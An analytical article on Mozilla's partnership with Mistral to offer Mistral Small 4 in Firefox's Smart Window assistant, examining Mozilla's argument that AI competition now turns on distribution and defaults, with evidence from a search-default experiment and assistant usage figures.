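# Mozilla's argument that AI competition is moving to which models reach people through browsers

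## Mozilla, Firefox Smart Window and the Mistral deal

Mozilla is the American organisation behind Firefox, a free, open-source web browser. On 16 September 2026 it announced a partnership with Mistral, a French AI company, that would add the company's Mistral Small 4 model to the AI assistant Mozilla was testing in Firefox. Mozilla used the announcement to make a broader argument that competition in AI had expanded from which model is best to which models people can reach, through which products, and with how much choice. The change to Firefox was modest, adding one more model to an optional feature, still in beta (a public test version), in three countries.

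In this argument, a *model* is the trained AI system that produces the answers, as distinct from the product people use to reach it. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that has run on a succession of OpenAI models. *Distribution* is how a model reaches people, whether through a browser, an operating system, an app or a website. A *default* is the option a person gets without choosing, like the search engine already set in a newly installed browser.

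### The two partners

The non-profit Mozilla Foundation owns the Mozilla Corporation, which develops Firefox. The corporation can sign commercial deals like any software firm, but its owner has no shareholders. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who speaks for Mozilla in the announcement, is the corporation's chief executive.

Firefox's best-known rivals are Google's Chrome, Apple's Safari and Microsoft's Edge. Google also owns a search engine and a family of leading AI models. Mozilla makes Firefox but has to get the large models behind its assistant from other companies.

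Mistral started in France in 2023. The Japanese software news site 窓の杜, in *「Firefox」がフランス企業のAIモデル「Mistral Small 4」を導入、「Smart Window」で利用可能に* (2026), describes it as a developer of open-weight models with an emphasis on languages other than English, and as a European alternative to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, and run the model on their own machines, though the training data and code may stay private. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters (Rudra, 2026, *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI*), so despite its name it is far too big for an ordinary laptop.

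Mistral does most of its business with companies rather than consumers. In its announcement of the deal, Mistral wrote that it had traditionally focused on serving enterprises and that partners like Firefox would let it reach consumers as well. The first of its four reasons for the deal was "Open technology needs open distribution". Publishing a model's weights makes the model available to engineers with suitable hardware, but does little for someone who wants help with a web page. To reach that person, Mistral needs a product. It has its own assistant, Vibe, but people have to seek it out, whereas Firefox users already have the browser open on their desktops.

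### How a question gets from the browser to a model

Smart Window, the product at the centre of the deal, is an optional type of Firefox window with a built-in assistant. It runs only on desktop computers and requires a Mozilla account. Firefox already let people open chatbots such as ChatGPT in a sidebar, but according to Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window*, those chatbots have no access to a person's open tabs or browsing history. The Smart Window assistant has access to both. It can summarise a page, compare several, find something the person looked at last week, or sort open tabs into groups.

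Suppose someone has three tabs open, each showing a different pair of headphones, and wants to know which would suit long flights. The help page and Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* between them give the route that the question takes:

1. The person types the question into the sidebar. Firefox automatically includes the page on screen, and the person adds the other two tabs with a plus button or by typing @.
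2. A small model on the person's own computer judges whether the text is a question for the assistant or an ordinary web search. If it is a search, Firefox can send it to the person's search engine.
3. For a question, Firefox assembles a prompt, which is the whole text that the large model will receive. It contains the question and the relevant material from the three pages. It may also contain "memories", notes about the person's interests that Mozilla's software has inferred from earlier browsing and chats.
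4. Firefox sends the prompt to a Mozilla server, and that server forwards it to a large model that an outside company provides.
5. The model generates an answer, Mozilla passes it back, and Firefox displays it in the sidebar.

Sometimes the three pages and the model's training are not enough to answer a question, such as one about this week's prices. Mozilla then queries Exa, a search company it works with, and the assistant uses the results.

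This sequence doesn't depend on a particular model. The same question about headphones could go to a Google model or to Mistral's, and the person would see the same sidebar, perhaps with a somewhat different answer. The outside company has no direct contact with the person because the request arrives from Mozilla's address. Mozilla runs the server that carries out step 4, which determines where the request goes.

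Mozilla shares the decision with its users. Its staff test candidate models, put a few on a menu and label each by its strength. In *Model choices in Smart Window*, Mozilla reserves the right to remove any of them at any time. Users pick a model on first use and can switch later. Those with the technical skill can also connect their own model, in which case their prompts bypass Mozilla's servers. Everyone else can use only the models Mozilla has selected.

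Mozilla has also matched models to specific tasks. In October 2026 it added a tool that helps people fill in online forms and another that watches web pages for changes. Europa Press' *Smart Window de Firefox ahora monitoriza cambios en páginas web* (2026) reports that the form tool uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the page-watching tool uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On that description, someone who had picked Mistral for chat would still be using a Google model for forms.

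Firefox opens a classic window by default. Version 151.0.2 added a setting that opens Smart Window at launch, but it works only for people who have already turned the feature on and completed its introduction. A model offered in Smart Window therefore does not reach every Firefox user the way a default search engine does.

### From AI Window to Firefox 155

Mozilla's *Introducing AI, the Firefox way* (2025) made the project public on 13 November 2025 under an earlier name, "AI Window". It presented the AI Window as a third type of window, alongside the classic and private ones. The feature was not yet available, but people could join a waiting list. Mozilla stressed that the window would be opt-in and that users could switch it off. By contrast, Mozilla said, browsers from AI companies force people to choose between using AI all the time and not using it at all.

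Mozilla later renamed the feature Smart Window and opened a beta in the United States and Canada, starting with Firefox 150. Rudra tried it in May 2026, when access was still limited, and found it more capable than he expected. In his later article on the Mistral deal, he recalled that it was useful for summarising a page and asking follow-up questions.

A larger update came in August. Mozilla's *Smart Window* described the aim as helping people finish what they start online. If someone planning a trip across dozens of tabs was interrupted, the assistant would use the open tabs and relevant history to show where they had left off. Thurrott's report was headlined *Mozilla Evolves Smart Window in Firefox Ahead of General Release*, while SiliconANGLE reported that Smart Window would stay in beta for the time being, in English, for users in the United States and Canada. Both can be right, since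 Mozilla could intend a general release without having set a date.

France followed within weeks, when Firefox 155 came out on 1 September 2026 and opened Smart Window to French users, as Lausson (2026) reported in *Ça y est, Firefox lance Smart Window en France*. Mozilla and Mistral announced their partnership fifteen days later. The announcement presents the French expansion and the new model together, but Mozilla had evidently been able to launch in France without a French model. Rudra points out that the beta's original line-up included nothing from a European laboratory. For the first two weeks, then, French users who stayed with Mozilla's menu were choosing among American and Chinese models.

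### What the companies announced on 16 September

Mozilla said Mistral Small 4 would become a new option for Smart Window users in the United States and Canada, and that Firefox users in France would get access to the beta and support in French. It also planned to expand further in Europe "later this year", in countries it did not name. Mozilla said it had chosen the model after evaluating its performance in Smart Window, including how well it handled several languages, and that people could still pick other models wherever the beta was available.

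Mozilla's sentence links the model to North America and the beta to France, so it is slightly unclear whether French users would also get Mistral's model. Mistral clarified in its own post the same day that its technology would help power Smart Window in both France and North America. Rudra also lists all three countries.

Mistral's models are one of several options in Smart Window, but elsewhere Mistral wrote more loosely that Smart Window "is now powered by Mistral models", which could give the impression that they run the whole assistant. Neither post mentions any payment between the companies, the contract's length, or the number of Smart Window users, so readers can't judge from the announcements how much distribution Mistral gained.

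The companies also differed on what would come next. Mistral said the United Kingdom and Germany were "expected to follow later this year". Rudra reported this as confirmation that the two countries were next, but Mistral's wording is weaker. The decision is also largely Mozilla's, since Mozilla controls where Smart Window is available.

### The rollout after the announcement

Being in an eligible country did not guarantee access. Mozilla's help page says the beta will reach Firefox users gradually, and in September the page still offered a waiting list for early access. On 25 September, *Firefox expands Smart Window beta rollout* (Cubbins, 2026) reported that Mozilla was extending the beta to more users.

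Since then Mozilla has mostly added features. The 7 October version of its public roadmap, *See what's next for Firefox*, listed three for Smart Window: the tool for resuming interrupted work, the page watcher and the form filler. It gave no date for a general release and named no new countries.

Europa Press still described Smart Window as a beta on 28 October, in the most recent dated account of the product's status. According to the agency, the form filler takes information from open tabs that the user selects and suggests entries for the blank fields. In early September, Mozilla's help page still listed filling out forms among the things the assistant could not do. The page watcher can run up to 15 tasks at once, each following up to five pages, such as those on a shop or jobs site, and it stops after 90 days if nothing has changed. Both tools launched in English in the United States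 and Canada, with other markets to follow "in the coming months". French users, who had been in the beta for eight weeks by then, were not in the first group to get either tool.

News coverage up to early December 2026 does not mention a launch in the United Kingdom or Germany, or a general release. This is fairly good evidence that none had happened, but it is not conclusive, because Mozilla launched in France through a routine version update and could have done the same elsewhere with less press attention. Both companies' announcements had said "later this year", which left less than four weeks as of 5 December.

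## What Mozilla argued, step by step

The rollout takes up only a few lines of Mozilla's September announcement. Most of the post is a case for why a deal between a browser maker and a model company should matter to people who may never join the beta. Mozilla did not set the case out in order, and its parts lie scattered between the opening paragraph, a statement from Enzor-DeMeo and the later sections. Together they come to five premises and a conclusion:

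1. Competition in AI now also concerns which models people can access, through which products, and whether they have a meaningful choice about AI at all.
2. A handful of companies with closed models, which people can use only through the owner's service or a licensed host, may come to control the browser, the search engine, the model and the services that connect them.
3. Such control makes it harder for new technology to reach users and compete on its merits.
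4. Meaningful choice is more than a personal liking for one model over another. Products have to work with several providers, and people have to be able to switch.
5. An independent browser that carries an independent company's model keeps the market open.

Conclusion: by bringing Mistral Small 4 to Firefox, Mozilla and Mistral expand competition in AI and preserve people's choice.

Mozilla's conclusion is roughly the post's title. The exact wording matters at several points, because small changes would make the premises much stronger or weaker.

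### How the browser comes in

Mozilla wrote that competition "has expanded" from the question of which model is best. Quality still matters in this argument, since the same post describes testing Mistral Small 4 before choosing it. On this view, a model can lose either because it is bad or because few products carry it.

The opening sentence refers to "products", a broad word that covers the phone apps, office software and operating systems through which people use AI. The browser first appears a paragraph later, when Mozilla describes the partnership as an alternative to "Big Tech-default browser ecosystems". Enzor-DeMeo explained the focus on browsers by arguing that the browser is central to people's experience of the web, so it should be a place where AI providers can compete and where open source "has a seat at the table".

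That step needs more support than he gave it, because any browser can open a chatbot's website, as Chrome can with Mistral's Vibe. The best answer to this objection is probably that a browser's built-in assistant can access open tabs and browsing history. If the most useful help comes to depend on that access, the browser's maker decides which models can provide it. Mozilla doesn't make this point, but without it the premise about access has little to do with browsers in particular.

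OpenAI launched a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in 2025 and has since discontinued it in favour of web access inside ChatGPT, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Mozilla is bringing AI to Firefox*. This may weaken Mozilla's argument, since it could mean that a popular AI company doesn't need a browser to reach people. In the same article, Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, suggested that new AI browsers have failed to take off partly because browsers are hard to build. Both could be true, but if Varma is right, few companies will ever reach users through their own browsers, and those that do will have more power over that route.

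Enzor-DeMeo argues that a browser "shouldn't be a one-way funnel". He is warning against a browser that channels all of people's questions towards one company's model and services, with no easy way out. He contrasts this with the freedom to explore, come across different ideas and technology, and decide where to go next.

The image covers two complaints. A browser might send every question to one company's model, or it might keep people talking to an assistant when they could be visiting websites. Mozilla had already made the second complaint in its November 2025 post on the AI Window, which contrasted products that keep people "locked in a conversational loop" with an assistant that guides them out to the wider web. Adding Mistral reduces dependence on one company's model but doesn't address the second complaint, because an assistant that summarises a page well enough to save someone a visit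 keeps that person in the sidebar whichever company trained the model. Displaying the web sources behind an answer, a feature described in Mozilla's *AI on your terms*, does more to send people to websites.

### Facts, forecasts and values

The claim that competition now extends to access is empirical, and usage figures could test it. It would hold if a model's share of users rose noticeably when a popular product carried it, and fail if people sought out the strongest model wherever it was. The warning about a handful of companies is a forecast. Mozilla wrote that "we are in jeopardy of" such control without saying how close the danger is, but it did state as present fact that AI integration is becoming "increasingly concentrated". The claim about merit is causal, and Mozilla hedged it too, writing that control by a few players "risks" closing the system. A single newcomer that broke through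 would therefore not prove it wrong.

Premise 4, on the meaning of choice, is mostly a statement of values. Mozilla wrote that people "deserve" the option of switching, and no usage figure could refute that. After users objected to his plans for AI in Firefox, Enzor-DeMeo had Mozilla quickly release a control that turns off the browser's AI features. Enzor-DeMeo (2026) reports in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that about 1% of users turned AI off completely in the following months, and 3% turned off specific features. He still concluded that having a way out is the most important thing. Varma said more bluntly in Thurrott's *Ajit Varma on the Future of Firefox and the Open Web* that "the choice is more important than whether people even use it."

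The view that an option is worth offering even if few people use it is coherent as a claim about what software makers owe people, but it isn't enough to support a claim about competition. If almost everyone stays with the model in front of them, the option to switch brings rival models almost no users, and the market is no more open than before. The Firefox figures are about turning AI off, so they can't show how many Smart Window users would change models. They do show that people can value a control, or at least that its maker can, even if few people use it.

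Mozilla presents the remaining premise, that an independent browser and an independent model company will keep the market open, as a prediction. It says the two companies "are betting" that independent, interoperable models can offer an alternative, and that they "aim" to keep the market open.

Mozilla's post includes no market data to support this argument, such as market shares, user numbers or figures on how often people switch models. Mozilla also doesn't name any of the companies it is warning about. These omissions are fairly normal for a partnership announcement, but they mean that Mozilla only asserts its factual premises.

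In *Mozilla President*, a June opinion article for Fortune, Mozilla's president Mark Surman (2026) had cited research by the investment firm a16z and OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many different models. Open-source models' share of the text processed there rose from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. This fits Mozilla's argument in that newcomers gained quickly where switching is easy, but it also shows that open models can grow substantially without a browser. The figures describe developers, who compare models as part of their work, so they are weak evidence of how people reading the news in Firefox would behave.

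### Does the conclusion follow?

If premise 5 is true as stated, the conclusion follows, because the Mistral deal is a case of an independent browser carrying an independent company's model. But the conclusion then depends on premise 5 alone, and the other premises only explain why it matters. Mozilla's actual wording is weaker, since two companies can aim to keep access open, and bet that they will, and still fail.

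Even if all of Mozilla's worries are justified, the Mistral deal might do little to address them, because the control Mozilla fears would mostly lie in other companies' browsers. People who use Chrome or Edge have the same built-in assistant after the deal as before it. Firefox could offer a choice of models for decades while other browsers closed theirs off. The deal would change the wider market only if many people moved to Firefox or if its example pushed other browser makers to offer rival models. Mozilla may expect one of these to happen, but it doesn't argue that either will.

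The premises also support other remedies at least as well as they support a partnership. A regulator could require a choice screen, which makes people pick an option instead of receiving a default, or could require browser makers to give outside assistants the same access to tabs as their own assistants have. The September post doesn't mention regulation, although Enzor-DeMeo had written in *Mozilla's next chapter*, his first post as chief executive, that it was already "shifting defaults".

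The phrase "closed-model companies" also combines two separate objections, one to models that outsiders can't inspect or run, and one to companies that own both the model and the browser. A company could publish its model's weights and still make that model the only one in its browser. A company with a closed model and no browser depends on other companies' products, just as Mistral does. So the argument about access supports having many suppliers, open or closed, and Firefox does carry closed models. The case for open models needs other reasons, such as Surman's point that anyone can inspect them and that governments and companies can own the infrastructure they build on. Mozilla also calls the Mistral alternative "open-source", which implies more openness than "open weight", the term Mistral uses for its own releases.

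It follows from Mozilla's argument that the deal gives people in the beta one more supplier to choose from and gives Mistral a way to reach people who would not have looked for it, but this is a smaller conclusion than the post's title suggests.

### Recommending Mistral "without removing user choice"

In the closing section, Mozilla says the arrangement gives Mistral, which has no browser of its own, a route to Firefox's users, and lets Mozilla recommend Mistral's model "without removing user choice". Mozilla implies a contrast with vertical integration, in which one company owns the browser, the search engine and the model and can use each to steer people to the next.

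The claim is literally true, since recommending one model doesn't remove others from the menu. But the recommendation only helps Mistral if some people follow it, and the more people do, the more Mozilla's preference determines which model they use. That would be a mild version of the influence Mozilla objects to in its rivals. If hardly anyone follows the recommendation, Mozilla avoids that influence, but Mistral gains little distribution. Mozilla's position works best between these extremes, where the recommendation gets people to try a lesser-known model and those who dislike it can easily switch.

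Mozilla's defence is that it has no model of its own to promote. In Mozilla's *Ajit Varma on Firefox’s new AI controls*, Varma said the company had not spent billions on a large language model it needed to force on users. Enzor-DeMeo made the same argument when he became chief executive in December 2025, saying "We're not incentivized to push one model or the other," according to Slashdot's *Mozilla's New CEO Bets Firefox's Future on AI*. Recommending Mistral doesn't contradict this, because a company can recommend a product it has no financial reason to favour, but it does make the undisclosed terms of the deal more interesting.

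This part of the argument depends on users having real alternatives. Mozilla wrote that Smart Window users can still choose from "a multitude of other AI models". According to its product page, users can choose one of three models offered by Mozilla or connect their own. "Multitude" is accurate only if it includes every model that a technically skilled person could connect.

### Mistral's version

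Mistral's companion post carries both companies' names and repeats Enzor-DeMeo's statement in full, but the two posts differ considerably in emphasis. Outside that statement, Mistral does not mention competition or the danger of a few companies controlling several layers of technology, and it leaves out premises 2 and 3, which give Mozilla's post its urgency.

In a statement that appears in both posts, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, describes the deal as "two open source advocates" bringing Mistral's work to Mozilla's users, and promises privacy, control and choice in AI-assisted browsing. He talks about what the partners will deliver and does not repeat Enzor-DeMeo's warnings.

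Mistral's four reasons follow the same pattern. The slogan "Open technology needs open distribution" comes closest to Mozilla's argument, but Mistral supports it mainly by citing Mozilla's two decades of campaigning for an open web and its own record of releasing open-weight models. "Open distribution" could mean either a browser whose code is open or a browser that is open to every model supplier. Firefox is roughly both, but a browser open to every supplier also helps closed models.

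The next reason is language and culture. Mistral writes that it is fine-tuning its models (training them further on selected material) to handle regional languages and dialects, and it contrasts this with AI that companies build in one place and export to others. Mozilla makes a more modest point, citing multilingual performance as part of why this model suited Smart Window. Mistral then turns to control and privacy, where it is more specific than Mozilla. Mozilla's servers do not save conversations by default, and partners such as Mistral agree to keep no data.

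Mistral's last reason is "sovereign AI", which usually means AI that a country or organisation can run and control without relying on a foreign supplier. The word does not appear in Mozilla's post. There is a slight tension between this goal and Mozilla's emphasis on choice, because a French user can choose a Google model from the menu, which does nothing for European sovereignty. A government that cared most about sovereignty might prefer a European default. Mozilla's argument does not support that, and Mistral does not ask for it, but the partners' reasons could eventually conflict on this point.

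### Earlier versions of the argument

Mozilla's own publications show that it had been working towards the argument for ten months, so its claim that competition had expanded "practically overnight" is hard to believe.

In its November 2025 post on the AI Window, Mozilla had already promised that Firefox users would never be locked into one ecosystem. It argued that AI was becoming a common way to use the web and that an independent browser was well placed to defend transparency, accountability and users' control. At that stage Mozilla's concern was for users, and it did not discuss whether smaller model companies could reach them.

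A week later, Mozilla wrote in *Rewiring Mozilla* that Microsoft's Internet Explorer had once held 95% of the browser market, and that Firefox cut this to 55% within a few years with the help of "a rebel alliance of sorts", a worldwide community of volunteers and developers. Mozilla now wanted a similar alliance for AI. The precedent is real, but it doesn't support only the September argument. Mozilla says Firefox gained ground on a dominant product by being better, because it was faster and blocked pop-up ads, and doesn't mention a larger partner helping to distribute it.

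The browser became central to Mozilla's argument in December, when the press release announcing Enzor-DeMeo's appointment quoted him calling it "AI's next battleground" (Mozilla, 2025). In his own post the same day, he called browsers "the control point for digital life" and said such changes played to Mozilla's strengths, openly acknowledging that Mozilla stood to gain. These statements contained most of premise 1, nine months before Mozilla made the full argument.

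Mozilla's *Owners, not renters*, an essay of 8 January 2026 by Raffi Krikorian, its chief technology officer, explains the worry about concentration in far more detail than the September post. Krikorian described closed applications running on closed models, which depend on closed data and closed computing power. Data improves the models, better models improve the applications, and the applications produce more data that only their owner can use. He compared the likely result to AOL, the American online service that gave its subscribers a walled-off version of the internet, but said AI would be far more centralised.

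Krikorian also conceded that closed AI systems were winning because they were "genuinely easier to use", and that he had chosen them himself for late-night projects. This bears directly on premise 3, because if he is right, closed systems owe at least part of their lead to merit, and better distribution for open models would not remove that advantage. He proposed making open tools as easy to use as closed ones. He named four places where a push could still change what becomes normal (developers' tools, data, models and computing power), and consumer browsers were not among them. The September post presents the obstacle as access, whereas Krikorian had presented it mainly as convenience. Both obstacles can coexist, but they call for different work, and putting Mistral into Smart Window helps with convenience only as far as Mozilla has built a good product around it.

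On 27 January Mozilla published its annual report, *State of Mozilla*, which again used the phrase "rebel alliance", this time to call on developers, activists, researchers, founders and investors. Mozilla warned that a few big companies wanted to control the "full stack" of AI, and listed hardware, software, data, energy and infrastructure. It did not list browsers or search engines, though "software" may cover them. The slogan "Do not accept default settings" is repeated across the page. In its plans for the year, Mozilla promised to look for new partners who could make open-source AI easier to use.

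In March, Mila (2026), the Quebec AI research institute, announced a partnership with Mozilla. The two justified it with much the same language about openness, sovereignty and less dependence on closed systems. But the partnership was a research project, beginning with private memory for AI agents, and it didn't give any model a route to the public. In June, Surman was still asking who controls the infrastructure behind AI, and he wrote little about browsers in his article.

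In June, Varma told The AI Report (*Ajit Varma, Firefox*, 2026) that browsers should let people pick any model and should not tie them to one company's assistant, and that open systems would win over time. The headline of his August interview with TechRadar (Moore, 2026, *Striking the right balance*) calls the browser "one of the most important layers of the AI era". *AI on your terms*, which Mozilla published shortly before the Mistral deal, argued that a browser with a single built-in model can concentrate data sharing as well as restrict flexibility. Mozilla left this privacy argument out of the September post.

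Varma had already made the point on which the Mistral deal depends. In heise online's interview *Head of Firefox*, he said that rival browsers allow only their own company's AI, while Firefox would treat models as it treats search engines and let people choose. The claim about rivals is too broad unless he meant only their built-in assistants. He added that Firefox's approach would give AI companies other than the giants a chance "to actually participate in browsers". In September Mozilla led its argument with that point, and for the first time could connect it to a European company.

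## Do defaults and distribution decide which AI models people use?

Mozilla's first premise is true only if at least some people use whatever model they are given instead of looking for the one they think is best. The closest experimental evidence comes from web search, where researchers have changed people's defaults and recorded what they did next. Usage figures for AI assistants are more direct evidence but much harder to interpret.

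### Why people stay with a default

People may keep their browser's default search engine because they never think about changing it, or because they decide that finding the setting isn't worth the trouble. They may also assume that the browser's developers picked the best option.

A fourth reason is lack of experience. People who have used only one search engine may underrate the others and so choose the familiar one even when asked to choose. A reminder or a simpler settings page would not change their choice, because they already choose the one they believe is best.

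*Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024) argues that Google's large share of browsers carries over into search, because Google Search has been Chrome's default since the browser first appeared and most users never change their defaults. Google had more than 90% of web searches worldwide, and Microsoft's Bing had about 3%. But these shares would look much the same if nearly everyone preferred Google. Telling the two explanations apart requires an experiment that changes the default for randomly chosen users.

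### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, did roughly this. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users of Chrome and Edge through Prolific, an online survey panel. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The final sample had 1,461 people, about 96% of whom used Google at the start. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups:

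| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches during the paid period | Bing's share by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | No payment | About 1% |
| Active choice | Asked people to pick a default engine and helped them set it | No payment | 2.5% |
| Paid trial | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | 60% | 22% |
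| Changed default | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 73% | 40% |

When asked to choose a search engine, only 1.2% of Google users in the active choice group switched to Bing, so very few had wanted Bing but not got round to switching. Among Bing users, 14% chose Google, although there were only 32 people in that group. If the result holds more widely, Microsoft's default in Edge keeps a larger share of its users from the search engine they prefer than Google's default in Chrome does.

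The trial paid people to use Bing. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31%, but $25 raised it only to 74%, so many people hardly cared which search engine they used and some cared a lot. A third of those who switched kept Bing when they had to choose again after the payments ended. In an exit survey that allowed several answers, 66% of the people who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

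Nobody asked people in the changed-default group to choose again. Among those who had accepted the offer, Bing still had 66% of searches after a week and 46% after two months. In the exit survey, 38% of those still using Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort. Inertia therefore explains part of the gap between 40% and 22% in the table, though more people also accepted the two-day offer in the first place.

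The researchers used a simple model to separate these effects. In a browser where one engine is the default, the alternative's share is

(1 − φ) × S(Δq − σ(1 − δ)).

Here φ is the fraction of people who never pay attention to the setting, Δq is how much better people think the alternative is than the default, and σ is the one-off inconvenience of switching. The weight δ is how much people care about the next two weeks relative to the present two, so the closer it is to 1, the less a one-off inconvenience matters. S converts the result into the share of attentive people who would pick the alternative, allowing for differences in taste.

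Allcott and colleagues estimated that switching costs were negligible but that 34% of users were inattentive (φ). On that estimate, a rival that every attentive user preferred would still get only about two-thirds of the browser's users. The formula has no separate term for implied endorsement, which would raise people's opinion of the default and so lower the rival's perceived advantage (Δq). The experiment can't isolate this effect because participants knew that researchers were paying them to change the setting.

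Removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share of searches from 11% to 24% in the model, leaving Google with about three-quarters. (In the 2025 working paper, Allcott and colleagues had put Bing's gain at 15 percentage points.) Making Bing the default in every browser would add 39 points to its share, but at a cost to users equivalent to $73 per person per year, because many would end up with an engine they liked less.

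The study covers only desktop computers, and its participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, one had done litigation consulting for Google, and Microsoft supplied search logs for a separate part of the analysis.

### What choice screens have changed

A choice screen addresses users' inattention and the effort of switching, but it doesn't give them experience with an unfamiliar product. In Allcott and colleagues' simulation, showing a search choice screen when Chrome is installed raised Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. They also cite an observational study by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), which found small effects from the choice screen Google introduced on Android phones in the European Union.

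A delayed choice screen looked more promising in the simulation. Browsers would start with Bing as the default and ask people to choose a search engine after they had used Bing for a while. Google's share fell by 15 percentage points, and users were on average about as well off as before. If AI models work in a similar way, a little-known supplier gains much more from an arrangement that gets people to try its model than from being listed on a choice screen.

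The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law governing the largest online platforms, has also required Apple and Google to show people screens for choosing a browser. The findings on search engines are only a rough guide to the effects of these screens. Many people already know Firefox, which should help it, but switching browsers can mean moving bookmarks and passwords.

It also matters who measures the effect. If a choice screen raises a small browser's share from 2% of users to 3%, its maker can truthfully announce 50% growth, while an economist studying the same market would find that the leader had lost at most one percentage point. Mozilla's counts of people who chose Firefox are useful evidence of whether the screens help Firefox, but showing whether they open up the market requires independent figures on all browsers, preferably including whether people still used their choice months later.

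### From search engines to assistants

Assistants differ from search engines in ways that could make defaults either weaker or stronger.

People in the search experiment mostly used one engine, and Google's users made about 98% of their searches on it. AI users seem to divide their use among more products. Apptopia (2026), which tracks app use, describes people using several AI apps and routinely choosing particular ones for particular jobs. Its research head, Tom Grant, thinks the market could resemble video streaming, with a few large services and room for specialists. Someone who already uses two assistants has less need of a browser to find a third. According to Sensor Tower research reported by The American Bazaar, people are also increasingly willing to switch, often in response to a particular event. For example, OpenAI's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense led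 to a surge in ChatGPT uninstalls.

Switching assistants could get harder, though. Changing search engines takes almost no effort, partly because people lose little by doing it. An assistant that has built up memories of someone's interests is harder to replace if those memories can't be transferred. In Smart Window, the browser keeps these memories, so switching should be harder mainly for people who leave Firefox, and much less so for those who only change the model.

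People may also learn less from trying another model inside a browser than they did from trying another search engine. Bing's results page looks different from Google's, but Smart Window's sidebar stays the same whichever model answers, so many people might not notice the change. If so, they would have little reason to switch from the model they started with. And since AI companies replace their models every few months, an opinion formed in a two-week trial goes out of date faster than an opinion of a search engine.

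The experiment produced one small result about AI itself. Participants compared Google's and Bing's AI chat on a scale from −2 (Google's is much better) to 2 (Bing's is much better). Among 156 Google users who accepted the $10 trial, the average rating started at −0.34 and rose by 0.64 over the two weeks, which put Bing slightly ahead. These ratings were personal impressions of 2024 products, but they suggest that people's opinions of AI products, too, depend on which ones they have used.

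### Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT

Google's Gemini has better placement than any other assistant. Google has built it into Android, Chrome, its search engine and its office software. Google counted 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and more than a billion by 11 August 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what's next* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) infers that a meaningful share of these users arrived through a default, and notes that Google hasn't explained how it defines a monthly active user.

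Estimates of Gemini's audience may depend a good deal on how a user is defined. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) cites an estimate from Sensor Tower, an app research firm, that Gemini had 662 million monthly users at the end of May. Google's own figure at about that time was 900 million. One possible explanation is that Google counts brief encounters with Gemini inside Android or Chrome that an outside firm doesn't detect. If so, much of the difference would be people who came across Gemini by default and used it lightly.

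Placement alone can't explain why the number of Gemini users more than doubled in fifteen months, because Android and Chrome were already widely used in May 2025. Google also released better models during that period. It extended Gemini's default placement too, by moving people over from Google Assistant, its older voice assistant, which it was due to shut down on Android in September 2026. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports that 63% of users talk to Gemini aloud, which is consistent with many of them using it as they had used Assistant.

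More than 100 million people use Gemini on Apple's iOS. Google doesn't control that operating system, so most of them presumably installed the app on purpose. 赵, in *追平OpenAI！Gemini月活用户突破10亿，为谷歌史上增速最快产品*, concludes that the great majority of users come from Android. That is probably right, though some of the users not on iOS must use Gemini on a computer.

Microsoft also gave its assistant, Copilot, excellent placement but has gained much less from it. It built Copilot into Windows and Edge and spent years adding it to Office. Yet fewer than 4.5% of commercial Microsoft 365 customers pay for Copilot, and far fewer return to it each week, according to *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026). Copilot was only the tenth most downloaded AI app of 2025, three places below Adobe's Acrobat Reader, in a Sensor Tower ranking reported by 9to5Mac.

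Both figures are imperfect measures of how much a default helps. The first concerns a paid product for businesses, so it also depends on price and company purchasing decisions. The second counts downloads of a mobile app, which people who use the free Copilot already in Windows don't need. Still, neither figure seems to show the kind of advantage Google gets from being Chrome's default search engine.

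The difference may be that a search default directs existing demand, while an assistant default only gives the product a chance to be noticed. People who type into an address bar have already decided to search, and the default only determines where the search goes. But people can ignore an assistant's button for years if they don't want an assistant.

Poor models are unlikely to explain Copilot's results, since Microsoft built it largely on OpenAI's models, the same family that ChatGPT uses. The product itself probably mattered more. Microsoft presumably saw room to improve it, since in August the company began combining its separate consumer and business Copilot apps, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unifies Consumer and Enterprise Copilot in Push for Single AI Platform* (2026).

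ChatGPT became the most popular assistant without a major browser or operating system behind it. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that it reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, faster than any earlier mobile app. OpenAI prefers to count weekly users. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was close to a billion of those in late July, though it was meant to reach that number by the end of 2025. Someone who opens an assistant once a month counts toward a monthly total but is missing from most weekly ones, so Google's billion monthly users aren't equivalent to OpenAI's weekly figure. The most natural reading, given by 赵, is that ChatGPT is still larger and Gemini may be growing faster.

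This counts against a strong version of Mozilla's premise, because ChatGPT reached people through its own website and app and did not need another company's default. Quality may not fully explain its popularity, however. ChatGPT was the first chatbot many people used, and if they underrate products they haven't tried, as Google's users underrated Bing, their habit could protect it much as a default would. A company launching an assistant now can't get the same head start.

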